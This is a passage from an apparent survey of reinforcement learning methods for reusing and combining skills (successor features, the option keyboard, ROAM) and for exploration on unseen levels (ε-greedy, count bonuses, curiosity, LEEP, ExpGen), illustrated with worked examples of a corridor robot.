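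| First move | ψ under the red policy | ψ under the blue policy | Values when w = (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.50 and 0.40 |
| Middle | (0.8, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.7) | 0.65 and 0.55 |
| Right | (0.2, 0.6) | (0, 1) | 0.40 and 0.50 |

On their own tasks, the red policy goes left, because 1 is more than 0.8, and the blue policy goes right, because 1 is more than 0.7. When both colours count equally, each of these choices is worth 0.5. GPI picks Middle, which is worth 0.65 and which neither policy would choose for its own task. Switching between the two policies could not produce that move at the junction, which is why Barreto and colleagues distinguish combining goals from alternating between skills.

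GPI never does worse than the best base policy if the values are accurate. Taking the middle passage and then following the red policy earns 0.65. In each later state, GPI picks an action whose value is at least as high as the value of the red policy's choice, so its total cannot fall below 0.65. The total may well be higher if the robot reaches a state from which the blue policy does better.

But GPI can still fall short of the best possible policy. If each base policy is optimal for its own task, the shortfall in any action's value is at most:

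2 / (1 − γ) × (φ_max × d + ε)

Here d is the distance from the new weights to the nearest weights the agent trained on, φ_max is the largest size of the feature vector, and ε is the largest error in the estimated values. With γ = 0.9, φ_max = 1, ε = 0 and d = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 2, and no return can exceed 10. At the junction, d is about 0.71 and the limit on the shortfall is about 14, which is more than the maximum return. The limit is therefore informative only for tasks close to the training tasks.

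### A blocked passage

All of this assumes only the reward has changed. If the dynamics change, successor features go out of date just as the corridor robot's action values did. Suppose someone closes a door across the middle passage. The stored ψ for Middle is still (0.8, 0.5), so GPI still values it at 0.65 and picks it, and the robot keeps pushing against the door and collects nothing. Either base policy would have earned 0.5, so the guarantee no longer holds.

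The robot can correct ψ if it keeps learning. If it pushes the door and then follows the red policy, it now loses one step and goes left, so with γ = 0.9 the correct ψ for Middle is (0.9, 0), worth 0.45. If each push moves the stored values a tenth of the way towards the correct ones, Middle falls below 0.5 after 14 pushes. The robot then takes one of the other passages, but it hasn't learned to open the door. A robot with the same ψ at many junctions would have to repeat this at each blocked one, unless its network generalised between junctions.

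### The option keyboard

GPI also applies the same weights throughout a task. *Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard* (Carvalho, Saraiva and colleagues, 2023) describes tasks where this is too rigid, such as one where the agent must avoid an object at some moments and approach it at others. The *option keyboard* of Barreto and colleagues lets the weights change by adding a second policy, called the player, that chooses them based on the current state. GPI then turns the weights into actions. The name comes from an analogy by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, in which each skill is a piano key and a combination of skills is a chord.

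In the original version, the agent has an extra action, with its own reward, that ends the current chord. The keyboard follows one set of weights until this action has the highest value, and then the player chooses again. The player can be almost any reinforcement learner, because it interacts with the keyboard as it would with an environment whose actions are weights.

Barreto and colleagues tested the option keyboard in a game in which an agent moves around a grid, eating food to keep two nutrients within healthy ranges. Both nutrients run down at every step, so the food the agent needs keeps changing. The agent learned one skill for each nutrient, and a higher-level player chose whether to seek, avoid or ignore each one, giving eight combinations, excluding "ignore both". They compared a learner that had only the two basic skills with one that had no skills, and the ranking of the two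 changed sharply between two versions of the game with different healthy ranges. The keyboard produced useful behaviour in both versions, even where the two skills were of little use by themselves.

The keyboard's advantage grows quickly with the number of goals. Ten nutrients would give 59,048 combinations of seeking, avoiding and ignoring, too many to learn as separate skills. The keyboard would need only ten skills, each evaluated for all ten nutrients, for a total of 100 value functions.

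In another test, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk to a target that moved each time the robot reached it. The robot first learned to walk in three directions, 120 degrees apart, for eight steps at a time. GPI combined these skills to make the robot walk in other directions, and it used combinations most when the intended direction was far from all three. A learner that controlled the eight joints directly struggled because it needed a long run of lucky movements to reach the target. Using whole skills helped, partly because they make better exploratory moves, and combining them helped considerably more. A player with more directions to choose from learned more slowly but eventually performed better.

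The same experiment compared GPI with another method, which adds up each skill's value for its own goal. In the junction example, this method would give Middle a value of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75. The robot may not be able to earn that much, because the sum counts both the red blocks it would collect under the red policy and the blue blocks it would collect under the blue one, and it can follow only one policy at a time. The robot can earn the 0.65 that GPI gives. GPI outperformed the other method with the walking robot, including when the skills came from the type of training that method was designed for.

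A player that practises in the changed world can also work around a stale ψ. At the blocked junction, the weights (1, 0) give Left a value of 1 and Middle 0.8, so the player can learn to use those weights just there, even though the task values both colours equally. This is an easier form of learning, but it still takes trials and reward.

Barreto and colleagues designed the features by hand. Carvalho and colleagues trained networks to discover the features and the task weights together, which is difficult because ψ has to predict features that are still changing. They report that their system adapted to long tasks in a simulated 3D playroom faster than the alternatives they tested. In these tasks, the agent had to place objects near one another.

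### Choosing the base policies

A keyboard's range depends on its base policies, and in earlier work the designers either assumed these or picked them with expert knowledge. One safe choice is a *convex coverage set*, which contains an optimal policy for every possible w. But its size often grows exponentially with the number of features. Alegre and colleagues developed a method that learns a new policy only when the keyboard cannot compose one:

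1. Learn one policy for some starting task, such as equal weights on all features.
2. Train the player on a selection of tasks, using the current base policies.
3. Test whether the keyboard can solve each of a set of candidate tasks, and stop if it can solve them all.
4. Otherwise, learn a new policy for one of the unsolved tasks, discard any policy that has become redundant, and return to step 2.

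The candidates are tasks at which the best available policy changes. At the junction, the red policy earns the weight on red and the blue policy earns the weight on blue, so the better policy switches at w = (0.5, 0.5). If a new policy could improve on the existing ones anywhere, the largest improvement would be at a point like this or at one of the extremes. At w = (0.5, 0.5), the keyboard already earns 0.65 by going through the middle. If no route earns more, the keyboard doesn't need a third policy for this task, but a convex coverage set would.

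To test whether the keyboard can solve a task, the method computes the *advantage* of each action, which is how much better the agent would do by taking that action once and then returning to the keyboard:

A(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (keyboard's value in the next state) − (keyboard's value in s)

Suppose the keyboard can earn 0.5 from the blocked junction. Turning the door handle earns nothing immediately but leads to a state from which the keyboard can earn 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.9, the advantage of turning the handle is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.31. If an action still has a positive advantage after the player has finished training, the base policies cannot express the best behaviour, and the agent needs to learn a new one.

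In practice the player is never perfectly trained, so small positive advantages can be errors. Alegre and colleagues average the positive advantages over transitions recorded while the base policies were learning, then add a policy for the candidate task with the highest average. The test therefore covers only actions in those records, and if the robot never turned the handle in training, the test can't show that turning it would help.

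Alegre and colleagues prove that their method produces a keyboard that is optimal for every linear task and has no more policies than a convex coverage set. The proof assumes that the learner finds an optimal policy for each task it trains on, and that the player finds the right weights whenever they exist. How many fewer policies the keyboard needs depends on the environment. If each task requires a different, separate corridor, no policy helps with another task and the keyboard needs them all.

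The experiments compared the method with SFOLS, which builds a coverage set and applies ordinary GPI. In a game where a cart mines two ores while saving fuel, the new method came close to the best possible performance with only two or three base policies. It also did better than SFOLS on a simulated motorway, where the tasks traded off speed, keeping to the right-hand lane and avoiding lane changes. In the last comparison, a robot arm moved a block, with two to eight target locations as features, and the new method's lead grew with the number of locations. Both methods had the same number of practice steps, and the new one used half of its steps to train the player.

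Another task had a reward that was not linear in its features. An agent on a 10 × 10 grid had to collect every item of one type before touching the other. A new player using the existing base policies learned to do this faster than a player from an earlier keyboard method, while a standard reinforcement learner trained from scratch failed. The new player still needed training on this task, so this was not a zero-shot result. In all of these experiments, the test tasks changed the reward but not the dynamics.

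### Switching between whole skills

When the dynamics vary, an agent can keep each skill whole and choose which one to run. Hawasly and Ramamoorthy (2012), in *Task Variability in Autonomous Robots*, compared this with training a single policy to do well on average across many versions of a world. In one test, an agent had to cross a small grid through either of two exits. A wind of unknown strength blew just before the exits, northwards in some episodes and southwards in others. The agent had one skill for each exit and could not practise in a new world.

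Their agent abandons a skill when the skill's best value at the current spot, across all training worlds, is lower than the average value of choosing again. Suppose the agent loses one point per step and the wind has blown it towards the northern exit. If the skill for the southern exit has never needed fewer than six steps from there, and the agent loses only four points on average after choosing again, it switches. Switching this way did at least as well as the single policy in almost 80% of test episodes. Hawasly and Ramamoorthy prove that it does no harm if the training averages underestimate the reward the agent can get in the new world, but acknowledge that this won't always be true.

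In a larger game, an agent gathered items while an enemy patrolled. It had one skill for reaching items, one for escaping and one for doing both, and it used the combined skill unless that seemed unlikely to succeed. It reached 90% of its final performance after about 100 rounds of 30 training episodes each, while the single policy needed more than 350. The single policy eventually caught up, so the advantage of switching was faster learning.

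A robot with thousands of skills needs a fast way to search them. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015) gave a six-legged robot a map of about 13,000 gaits, built in a simulation of the undamaged robot. The map arranged gaits by how much of the time each leg touched the ground, and it kept the fastest gait they found for each pattern. After the robot was damaged, it used the simulated speeds as first guesses, then tried gaits one at a time and corrected the guesses with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that estimates each gait's speed and the uncertainty of that estimate, assuming that similar gaits perform similarly.

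Suppose the map predicts a speed of 0.30 metres per second for a gait, but the damaged robot reaches only 0.10, a shortfall of 0.20. If another gait's speed has a correlation of 0.8 with the first gait's speed, its estimate drops by 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16, perhaps from 0.28 to 0.12. A gait with a correlation of 0.1 drops by only 0.02, perhaps from 0.25 to 0.23, so it is the better one to try next. One bad trial can therefore rule out a whole region of the map. The search also favours gaits with uncertain estimates, and it stops when the best speed measured so far is at least 90% of the best speed still predicted. The robot found a working gait in under two minutes after each of five kinds of damage, including a missing leg.

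The robot doesn't need to diagnose its injury, because it only compares speeds. But testing each gait takes several seconds of walking badly. *Adapt On-the-Go* (Chen, Chada and colleagues, 2023) also counts the method among those that assume a fresh start for every attempt, which a robot on a rescue mission may not get.

The ROAM method switches between skills within a single attempt, a setting known as single-life reinforcement learning. Each skill i has a value function Vᵢ, learned in training, that estimates the reward the skill will earn from the current state. At every step, ROAM picks a skill at random with probabilities proportional to exp(Vᵢ). If there are two skills and one has a value higher by 1, ROAM picks it with a probability of 73%. If its value is higher by 5, the probability is over 99%.

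This fails if a skill's value is too high in states where the skill has never run. Chen and colleagues therefore adjust the value functions before deployment. They take states from each skill's training data and train the values to identify which skill each state came from. If state s came from skill i, and pᵢ is the probability that ROAM would pick that skill there, the training loss is:

(1 − β) × (usual error in the values) + β × (−log pᵢ)

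The second term raises the value of the skill that visited the state and lowers the values of the others. In one simulation, it cut the average value that skills gave to one another's states from 746 to 543, while the average for their own states stayed at 779. Chen and colleagues prove that, with a large enough β, a skill that is unfamiliar with a state cannot give it a higher value than a skill that is familiar with it. Familiarity is not the only factor, however. When they cut one skill's training data from 40,000 steps to 5,000, ROAM still picked it 53% of the time in a situation that suited it.

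They tested ROAM on a simulated four-legged robot. In one test, the robot had learned nine ways of limping, each with a different joint frozen, and then had to walk 10 metres while the three remaining joints froze at different times. In the other, it had four skills, each learned with one slippery foot, and then met surfaces that were more slippery still, sometimes under two feet at once. The average numbers of steps to finish were:

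| Method | Slippery feet | Frozen joints |
|---|---|---|
| Keep training one policy | 8,089 | 3,797 |
| ROAM, switching only | 1,268 | 1,565 |
| ROAM, switching and further training | 1,018 | 1,199 |

Most of the gain came from choosing the right skill, but the added training term also mattered. On slippery surfaces, the robot needed 7,610 steps with β = 0.01 and 772 with β = 0.5. Adding nine irrelevant skills from the other test raised the average there only slightly, from 1,018 steps to 1,141.

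Chen and colleagues then gave a real robot five skills: normal walking and four gaits that each had a joint frozen in a different leg. The robot had to drag luggage or walk with its front feet in roller skates, neither of which it had done in training. They compared ROAM with normal walking alone and with a classifier that picked the skill whose training data looked most like the current state. Each average below comes from three trials, and the falls include times when the robot needed readjusting.

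| Task | Walking only | Classifier | ROAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragging 6.2 kg | 45.3 s, 2.3 falls | 42.7 s, 3.0 falls | 25.7 s, 0.7 falls |
| Dragging a load that varied from 2.4 to 4.2 kg | 32.0 s, 1.0 falls | 28.3 s, 1.3 falls | 24.3 s, 0.3 falls |
| Front feet in roller skates | Did not finish | 62.3 s, 2.7 falls | 27.3 s, 1.0 falls |

When the robot dragged luggage, it often used the gait it had learned for a frozen joint in the leg tied to the load, because that gait pulls with the other three legs. A skill learned for an injury also suited a different problem that placed similar demands on the body. ROAM was faster and fell less often on every task, though three trials are too few to measure the advantage precisely.

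### Behaviours outside the range of the skills

ROAM is limited to what its skills can do, apart from small adjustments through further training. Chen and colleagues accept that some situations will be too different from anything the robot has practised. The keyboard can produce actions that none of its base policies would choose, but it has limits too.

Alegre and colleagues prove that a keyboard cannot solve some tasks, whatever its base policies. For example, suppose a robot may open one of four boxes. One is empty, one holds two red blocks and one blue, one holds one red and two blue, and one holds one red and one blue. The reward is 2 for opening the box with one block of each color, 0 for the empty box and −3 for either of the other two.

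The box with one of each outscores the box with an extra red block only if the weight on red is negative, and it outscores the box with an extra blue block only if the weight on blue is negative too. But when both weights are negative, the empty box scores highest. On a graph of red against blue blocks, the box with one of each is inside the triangle formed by the other three, and a weighted sum is always highest at a corner. The designer could solve this by adding a feature for that box, but only after realising that the box matters.

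The corridor robot has the same problem. However it weights or orders its skills, it cannot open the door unless one of their movements happens to work the handle.

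## Exploring: random actions, bonuses and trained exploration

The corridor robot can also look for a way to open the door by trying motor commands and watching what happens. The simplest method is to pick commands at random. How well this works depends largely on how much progress a wrong command undoes.

### The cost of random actions

Suppose the robot chooses between two commands at every step, and the door opens after ten correct commands in a row. Any wrong command lets the handle spring back, so the robot has to start again. A robot that flips a coin at each step needs 2,046 commands on average. Getting the first correct command takes 2 commands on average, and each further correct command in the row adds twice as many as the one before, so the total is 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024.

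Now suppose the robot is on a line, ten cells from its goal, and a wrong command only moves it back one cell. At the first cell, it can only move forward. It then needs an average of 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 19, or 100, commands to reach the goal. Doubling the distance raises this average to 400, while doubling the number of correct commands needed for the door raises the door's average to about 2.1 million.

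Random actions are therefore good enough when mistakes do little harm and the solution is fairly short. They also take longer to succeed when there are more choices at each step. With four commands to choose from instead of two, the ten-command door takes about 1.4 million commands. Random search can run into this "curse of dimensionality", as Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) note in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*. An arm with seven joints, each of which can turn either way or stay still, has 2,187 possible commands at every step.

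Random actions can fail to reach a distant goal even when a mistake sets the agent back only one step. Fernández and Veloso (2006), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, simulated a robot that had 100 moves to reach a goal in an office of 24 by 21 cells. When it moved at random, it received almost no reward. A hundred random moves in open space typically leave a robot only about ten cells from where it began, and the office walls made it even harder to get far.

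Many learning agents act at random only occasionally. An ε-greedy agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise follows its current policy. If ε is 0.1 and there are four commands, each command the policy would not choose has a 2.5% chance of being picked. Suppose a robot can open a door only by giving three specific commands in a row, none of which its policy would choose. An ε-greedy robot gets them right in one attempt out of 64,000, while a fully random robot does so in one out of 64. The ε-greedy robot spends most of its time pushing against the door, because that is the action its old policy selects.

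### Randomness in a trained policy

A trained policy usually gives several actions some probability, so an agent that samples from it already acts partly at random. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared sampling with always taking the most probable action on eight of the 16 games in Procgen. Procgen generates the levels of each game, so an agent can train on some levels and play others it has never seen. The agents learned with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) on 200 levels of each game.

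In the game Miner, trained agents scored 5.93 on unseen levels when they sampled their actions and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. A player choosing uniformly at random scored 1.17. In Heist, a maze game in which the agent must collect keys and open coloured locks to reach a gem, trained agents completed about 29% of unseen levels by sampling and 5% by taking the most probable action. Random play completed 32%.

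A likely reason is that an agent with a fixed choice in each state can repeat a failing movement until the level ends, much as the clothing classifier repeated its wrong guess. Keshari did not isolate this cause. Randomness does not always help, since taking the most probable action scored higher in two other games, FruitBot and BossFight.

For the clothing task, Ghosh and colleagues worked out that an agent without memory should guess each label with a probability proportional to the square root of the chance that the label is right. If a picture has an 80% chance of being a boot and a 20% chance of being a sandal, the agent should guess "boot" two-thirds of the time and "sandal" one-third, which takes 1.8 guesses on average. An agent that remembers its wrong guesses and rules them out needs 1.2.

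The best amount of randomness therefore depends on how unsure the agent is about the picture in front of it. Ghosh and colleagues prove that methods that add randomness without accounting for this uncertainty can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

### Repeating an action

An agent that picks a random action at every step keeps undoing its own moves. It needs 10,000 moves on average to reach a goal 100 cells away along a line. If it repeats each choice for ten moves, it needs an average of 100 choices, or 1,000 moves.

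Repeating actions helps when a solution contains long stretches of the same action, as crossing a room does, but it makes some other problems impossible. If the robot must grasp the handle, turn it and pull, with one command for each, it can never produce that sequence while repeating every command ten times. The designer therefore needs to know roughly how long a useful movement lasts.

### Bonuses for unfamiliar states

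Instead of acting at random, an agent can keep track of what it has tried and earn extra reward for trying something else. The background to *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) gives a common form of this bonus:

new reward = ordinary reward + β / √N(s, a)

N(s, a) is how many times the agent has taken action a in state s, and β sets how much exploration matters. With β = 1, the first attempt earns a bonus of 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1.

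Suppose, for simplicity, that the robot at the door adds the bonus directly to its stored action values when it chooses. Moving right still has its outdated value of 0.81, and every other command has a value of 0. With the bonus, an untried command has a value of 0 + 1 = 1. After the robot has pushed against the door 27 times, the value of another push is slightly less than 1, so the robot tries something else. An ε-greedy robot with the same stored values would keep returning to the door indefinitely unless it corrected them.

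If the agent keeps its counts for the whole of training, the bonus fades as the world becomes familiar. Resetting the counts at the start of each episode keeps rewarding the agent for covering new ground within that episode, which is useful if the layout changes every time. Either way, exact counts are of little use when the state is a camera image, because hardly any image occurs twice. The agent then needs an approximate measure of how much a new state resembles old ones.

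### Curiosity

The prediction errors used to detect unfamiliar situations can also serve as bonuses. In the form often called curiosity, the agent earns a larger bonus the worse it predicts the next state. The robot's first push against the door earns a large bonus. As the robot learns that the door blocks the way, the bonus for pushing shrinks and the robot becomes more likely to try other commands.

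Some things stay unpredictable however long the agent watches them. A robot rewarded for prediction errors could stay in front of a television showing static, since its model can never predict the next frame. Ensemble disagreement is less vulnerable to this problem because, with enough experience of the static, all the networks should predict the same average grey. Their predictions then match, even though they are wrong about every frame.

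A random target network's output depends only on the current observation, so there is always a correct answer to learn. But each new pattern of static can still look unfamiliar, and the bonus may fade slowly.

A bonus normally changes an agent's behavior only after the agent has reached a state, collected the bonus and updated its policy, often over many episodes. Bonuses also don't make the first discovery any easier if the agent needs a long sequence of correct commands to reach anything new.

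### Existing skills as exploratory moves

An agent that already has skills can explore with those instead of single commands. Fernández and Veloso had their office robot use a policy for an old goal while learning routes to new ones. The robot began each attempt by following the old policy, and the probability of following it fell by 5% at each step. The robot increasingly followed its new policy instead, with some random moves. By about the fourteenth step, it used the old policy half of the time, the new policy a quarter of the time and random moves for the rest.

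When the old policy led to a goal in the same room as the new goal, the robot's average discounted reward passed 0.15 within 100 attempts and stayed around 0.2 after 400. A robot that had no old policy and always followed its current best policy reached only about 0.1 after 2,000 attempts. But two old policies for quite different goals kept the reward below 0.05, worse than learning from scratch. The difference in reward was clear after only 25 attempts, so the robot could tell early which old policy was most useful.

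In the SkillS method, from *SKILLS* (Vezzani, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022), a policy called the scheduler chooses which skill to run and for how many steps, and learns from the task reward. A new skill learns from everything the robot does, including what it does under the old skills. The old skills stay frozen, so the robot cannot forget them, and the new skill can do things that none of them does. The scheduler can also choose the new skill, and does so more often as that skill improves.

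Vezzani and colleagues tested SkillS on a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for completing a task. The arm had to lift a block, stack two blocks, build a pyramid and stack three blocks, with skills from the easier tasks available for the harder ones. They compared it with several other ways of reusing the same skills:

- *Fine-tuning* continues to train the old skills themselves. It can ruin a skill before the robot earns its first reward.
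- *Distillation* trains a new policy to imitate the old skills or penalises it for departing from them. A weak penalty transfers little, and a strong one stops the policy from improving on the skills.
- A *hierarchical* method keeps the old skills frozen, adds a new one and learns how to mix them, but can switch between them at every step.

SkillS was the only method that learned all the tasks. The others had trouble learning to stack one block on another even when they could already lift one. Most of the advantage seems to have come from running each skill for more than one step at a time. When Vezzani and colleagues made the scheduler choose again at every step, it failed to learn stacking from several imperfect skills. Fixed durations worked better, but the best duration differed between tasks. On the three-block stack, no fixed duration did as well as letting the scheduler choose how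 long to run each skill.

The advantage was smaller in other cases. Every method did about equally well when given one nearly perfect stacking skill. SkillS was also no better than the best alternatives when a simulated humanoid had to adapt a single goal-scoring skill to different dynamics. SkillS learned nothing when it had only irrelevant skills, such as reaching for the wrong block. Adding more skills made the three-block stack harder to learn, probably because the scheduler had more combinations to search.

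These results concern agents that can practise a new task over hundreds or thousands of attempts. An agent that gets only one attempt must already know how to explore.

### Acting at random where an ensemble disagrees

Ghosh and colleagues built an agent that becomes more random when it is unsure. Their method, called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), follows from the hidden-task view, in which limited training leaves the agent unsure which environment it is in. It trains four policies together, each on a different random sample of the training levels. At test time, the agent takes the highest probability that any of the four policies gives each action, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1.

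If all four policies give left a probability of 1 at a junction in a maze, the agent goes left. If three give left a probability of 1 and the fourth gives right a probability of 1, the highest probability for each direction is 1, so the agent picks each half of the time. If it averaged the policies instead, it would go left 75% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues tried averaging, and it did worse on unseen mazes.

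Training also penalises each policy for differing from the combined one. This encourages the policies to find behaviour that works across all the samples instead of memorising four separate sets of routes. An ensemble without the penalty did better than a single PPO agent but worse than LEEP.

With 200 training levels, LEEP outperformed PPO on unseen levels of the Procgen games Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it on BigFish. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's score on unseen mazes, unlike LEEP's, fell during training until it was below that of the untrained, random policy. But LEEP still explores by choosing at random among the actions its policies favour, so it has the drawbacks described above.

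### ExpGen

Zisselman and colleagues replaced these random actions with a policy trained to explore. Their method, ExpGen (Explore to Generalize), trains this policy separately from an ensemble of ten policies that seek the game's reward.

The exploration policy learns to spread its visits as evenly as possible over the states it can reach. A standard measure of this is the *entropy* of the visits, where d(s) is the share of the episode spent in state s:

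H = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

In a corridor of four cells, equal time in each gives an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39. An agent that spends 97% of its time in one cell and 1% in each of the others gets about 0.17. Calculating this for a game would require knowing how often each possible screen appears, so Zisselman and colleagues estimate it from distances. At each step, the exploration policy earns

r = log ( distance from the current screen to its k-th nearest neighbour among earlier screens in the episode )

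The method first shrinks each screen from 64 × 64 to 21 × 21 pixels, then measures the distance between screens by how much their pixels differ. A distance of 4 earns 1.39 and a distance of 2 earns 0.69, so the agent does best by continually producing screens unlike those it has already seen. With k = 2, one identical earlier screen does not ruin the reward, so the agent should lose less reward when it walks back out of a dead end.

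The policy has a memory, which it needs to avoid places it has already visited. In Maze, where a mouse looks for a piece of cheese, the policy earned over 90% as much exploration reward as a hand-written agent that follows the right-hand wall. It also learned to avoid the cheese, because reaching the cheese ends the level and stops the reward. The exploration policy is therefore useless for solving a maze unless something else takes over near the goal.

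The ensemble provides that. Its ten policies have no memory and learn from the game's ordinary reward, starting from different random weights. When playing an unseen level, ExpGen works as follows:

1. Each of the ten policies proposes an action.
2. If enough of them agree, the agent takes that action. In Maze, "enough" is six.
3. Otherwise, the exploration policy takes over for a random number of steps.
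4. The ensemble then votes again from wherever the agent has ended up.

If five policies choose left at a junction, three choose right and two choose down, the mouse explores. It may reach a place that resembles one from training, where the policies agree and can direct it to the cheese.

Exploring for a random number of steps prevents a loop. Suppose the exploration policy moves the mouse from cell A to cell B, where the ensemble agrees on going back to A. If the mouse took only one exploratory step each time, it could go back and forth until the level ended. ExpGen draws the number of steps from a geometric distribution in which each extra step halves the probability. Most explorations are therefore short, but eventually one takes the mouse well past B.

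### Results on unseen levels

Zisselman and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game for 25 million steps, then tested them on new levels. The table gives average scores over ten training runs. IDAAC trains an agent to ignore irrelevant features of the screen, and the last column gives scores for ExpGen with an ensemble of IDAAC agents instead of PPO agents.

| Game | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen | IDAAC | ExpGen with IDAAC |
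|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Leaper | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 23.3 | 23.6 |

A completed level of Maze or Heist is worth 10 points, so ExpGen's average scores correspond to solving 83% of the unseen Maze levels and 74% of the unseen Heist levels. The usual Procgen scale treats a score of 5 on Maze or 3.5 on Heist as trivial. PPO scored barely above 5 on Maze and below 3.5 on Heist, so it had learned very little that carried over to unseen levels. Training it for twice as long hardly changed its scores on either game.

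The trained exploration policy accounts for most of the gain on Maze. When Zisselman and colleagues kept the ensemble but had the agent act randomly after a split vote, it scored 6.2. Ensemble size mattered much less, with four policies scoring 8.0 and ten scoring 8.2. A single PPO agent trained on a mixture of game reward and exploration reward also did worse than ExpGen.

ExpGen did not help on every game. On Plunder it scored 5.5, compared with 7.8 for PPO and 23.3 for IDAAC. The levels of such games look quite different from one another, and an agent that ignores those differences can play well without exploring. On Leaper, ExpGen scored 4.0 and PPO scored 4.9, but both scores varied by about 2 between runs. Exploration is also unlikely to have caused that gap, because the voting threshold for Leaper was one out of ten, and any action a policy proposes has at least one vote.

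Zisselman and colleagues tuned this threshold for each game, from one vote on several games to eight on Heist. A designer facing an unfamiliar task would have to guess it. The unseen levels also came from the same generator as the training levels, so the results show that ExpGen can handle new layouts but don't test it on new kinds of object. At the corridor's closed door, the ten policies would probably agree on moving right, so the exploration policy would never take over. Jiang and colleagues argue more broadly that a fixed simulator can only provide experience of what its designers built into it, however well an agent explores.

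### How well the exploration transfers

ExpGen relies on the exploration policy working in levels it has never seen. Zisselman and colleagues measured this with the train-test gap, which is the percentage of the training score that an agent loses on unseen levels. With 200 training levels, they report:

| Game | Agent trained to explore | Agent trained for game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
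| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

The exploration policy had the smaller gap in all 16 games except Ninja, so it transferred well even in games where ExpGen gained nothing from it.

The 1.7% figure is probably too low. In separate runs on Maze that varied k from 1 to 10, the gap was 7.7% for the chosen k = 2 and between 12.7% and 19.7% for the other values. All these gaps are still well below 38.8%.

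The two columns also measure losses in different kinds of reward, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Keshari recommends reading such gaps against the score of a random player on the same levels. PPO scored 9.1 on training mazes and 5.6 on new ones, a loss of 38%, but measured from the trivial score of 5, it lost 85% of what it had gained by learning. A comparable baseline for the exploration reward would show how much of that score an agent earns just by moving around.

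### Why exploration might generalize better

Nobody has fully explained why the exploration policy transfers so well, and Zisselman and colleagues leave part of it as an open theoretical problem. They suspect that an agent trained for reward can easily memorise solutions, such as the route through each training maze. An agent trained to explore gains less from memorising each maze, because a simple rule such as following the right-hand wall explores many different ones.

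They also give a more formal argument. The exploration policy is trained without the game's reward, so it can't contain information about where the rewards were in training. Results in learning theory limit how badly a learner can generalize when it retains little information about its training data. But the policy was trained on particular walls, and this argument doesn't explain why it also works with new ones.

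Weltevrede and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on what the agent sees in training. In their example, an agent starts at the end of one arm of a cross and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training tasks has its own starting arm and background colour. An agent that always takes the best route sees each colour with only one correct action, so it can learn to act on the colour and ignore its position. It then has no basis for choosing an action when the background is white, a colour it never saw in training. An exploring agent visits all four arms against every background, so colour no longer predicts the correct action.

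Exploring has a drawback here too, because it adds states whose values the agent may estimate badly. Adding random moves to the training data of an agent in a small world of four rooms slightly improved its performance on new layouts but made its value estimates less accurate. A method called Explore-Go starts each training episode with a period of pure exploration, then trains the agent normally from wherever it ends up. This improved performance on new layouts further and made the value estimates more accurate. The explanation applies most directly to agents that learn a task after exploring. A similar effect may help an exploration policy, since it also visits far more of each level than an agent that heads straight for the goal, but these experiments did not test that.

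*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) provides some theory and experiments on imitation. Some people demonstrated Maze and Heist while seeing only the area around their character, so they had to explore. Others saw the whole level and could go straight to the goal. The researchers then trained a separate policy to copy each kind of demonstration. Both policies saw the full screen, but the one that copied the explorers did better on unseen levels. The result was similar for a real robot arm fitting pegs into holes, where copying worked better if the person controlling the arm could not see the shape of the hole.

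They also prove a limit on how much worse the copied policy can be than the best policy for each task. One term in this limit is proportional to

√(I / m)

where I is the amount of information about the particular task that the demonstrator uses, and m is the number of tasks demonstrated. Cutting I to a quarter halves this term, which is the same improvement as demonstrating four times as many tasks. Other terms allow for mistakes in copying and for any cost of hiding information from the demonstrator. The proof covers policies that copy a demonstrator, not an exploration policy that learns from its own reward, so it supports the intuition behind ExpGen without settling the question.

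### Newer exploration methods

Most exploration policies need a lot of practice, because the agent has to act for whole episodes to find out how evenly it visits states. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026) avoids this by calculating how often a policy will visit each state in the long run. Its method, EVE, gets these frequencies from the leading eigenvectors of a matrix based on the transitions between states. In deterministic grid worlds, EVE matched methods that rely on practice. A robot facing an unexpected door could not build the right matrix until it had learned what the door does.

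Two other methods use exploration to prepare an agent for goals it will receive later. Both build on forward-backward representations, which, like successor features, let an agent derive a policy for a new reward without further training. The agent's abilities depend on the experience it has collected. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) therefore uses the agent's epistemic uncertainty to guide its exploration, and tests the resulting policies on 15 simulated control tasks.

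*Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the agent choose the behaviours that are rarest in its experience so far. The method is meant for robots trained in simulation and then used in the real world, so it also rewards natural-looking movement. Otherwise a robot could keep finding new ways to move that have no practical use.

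## Agents trained to adapt, and tasks outside their training

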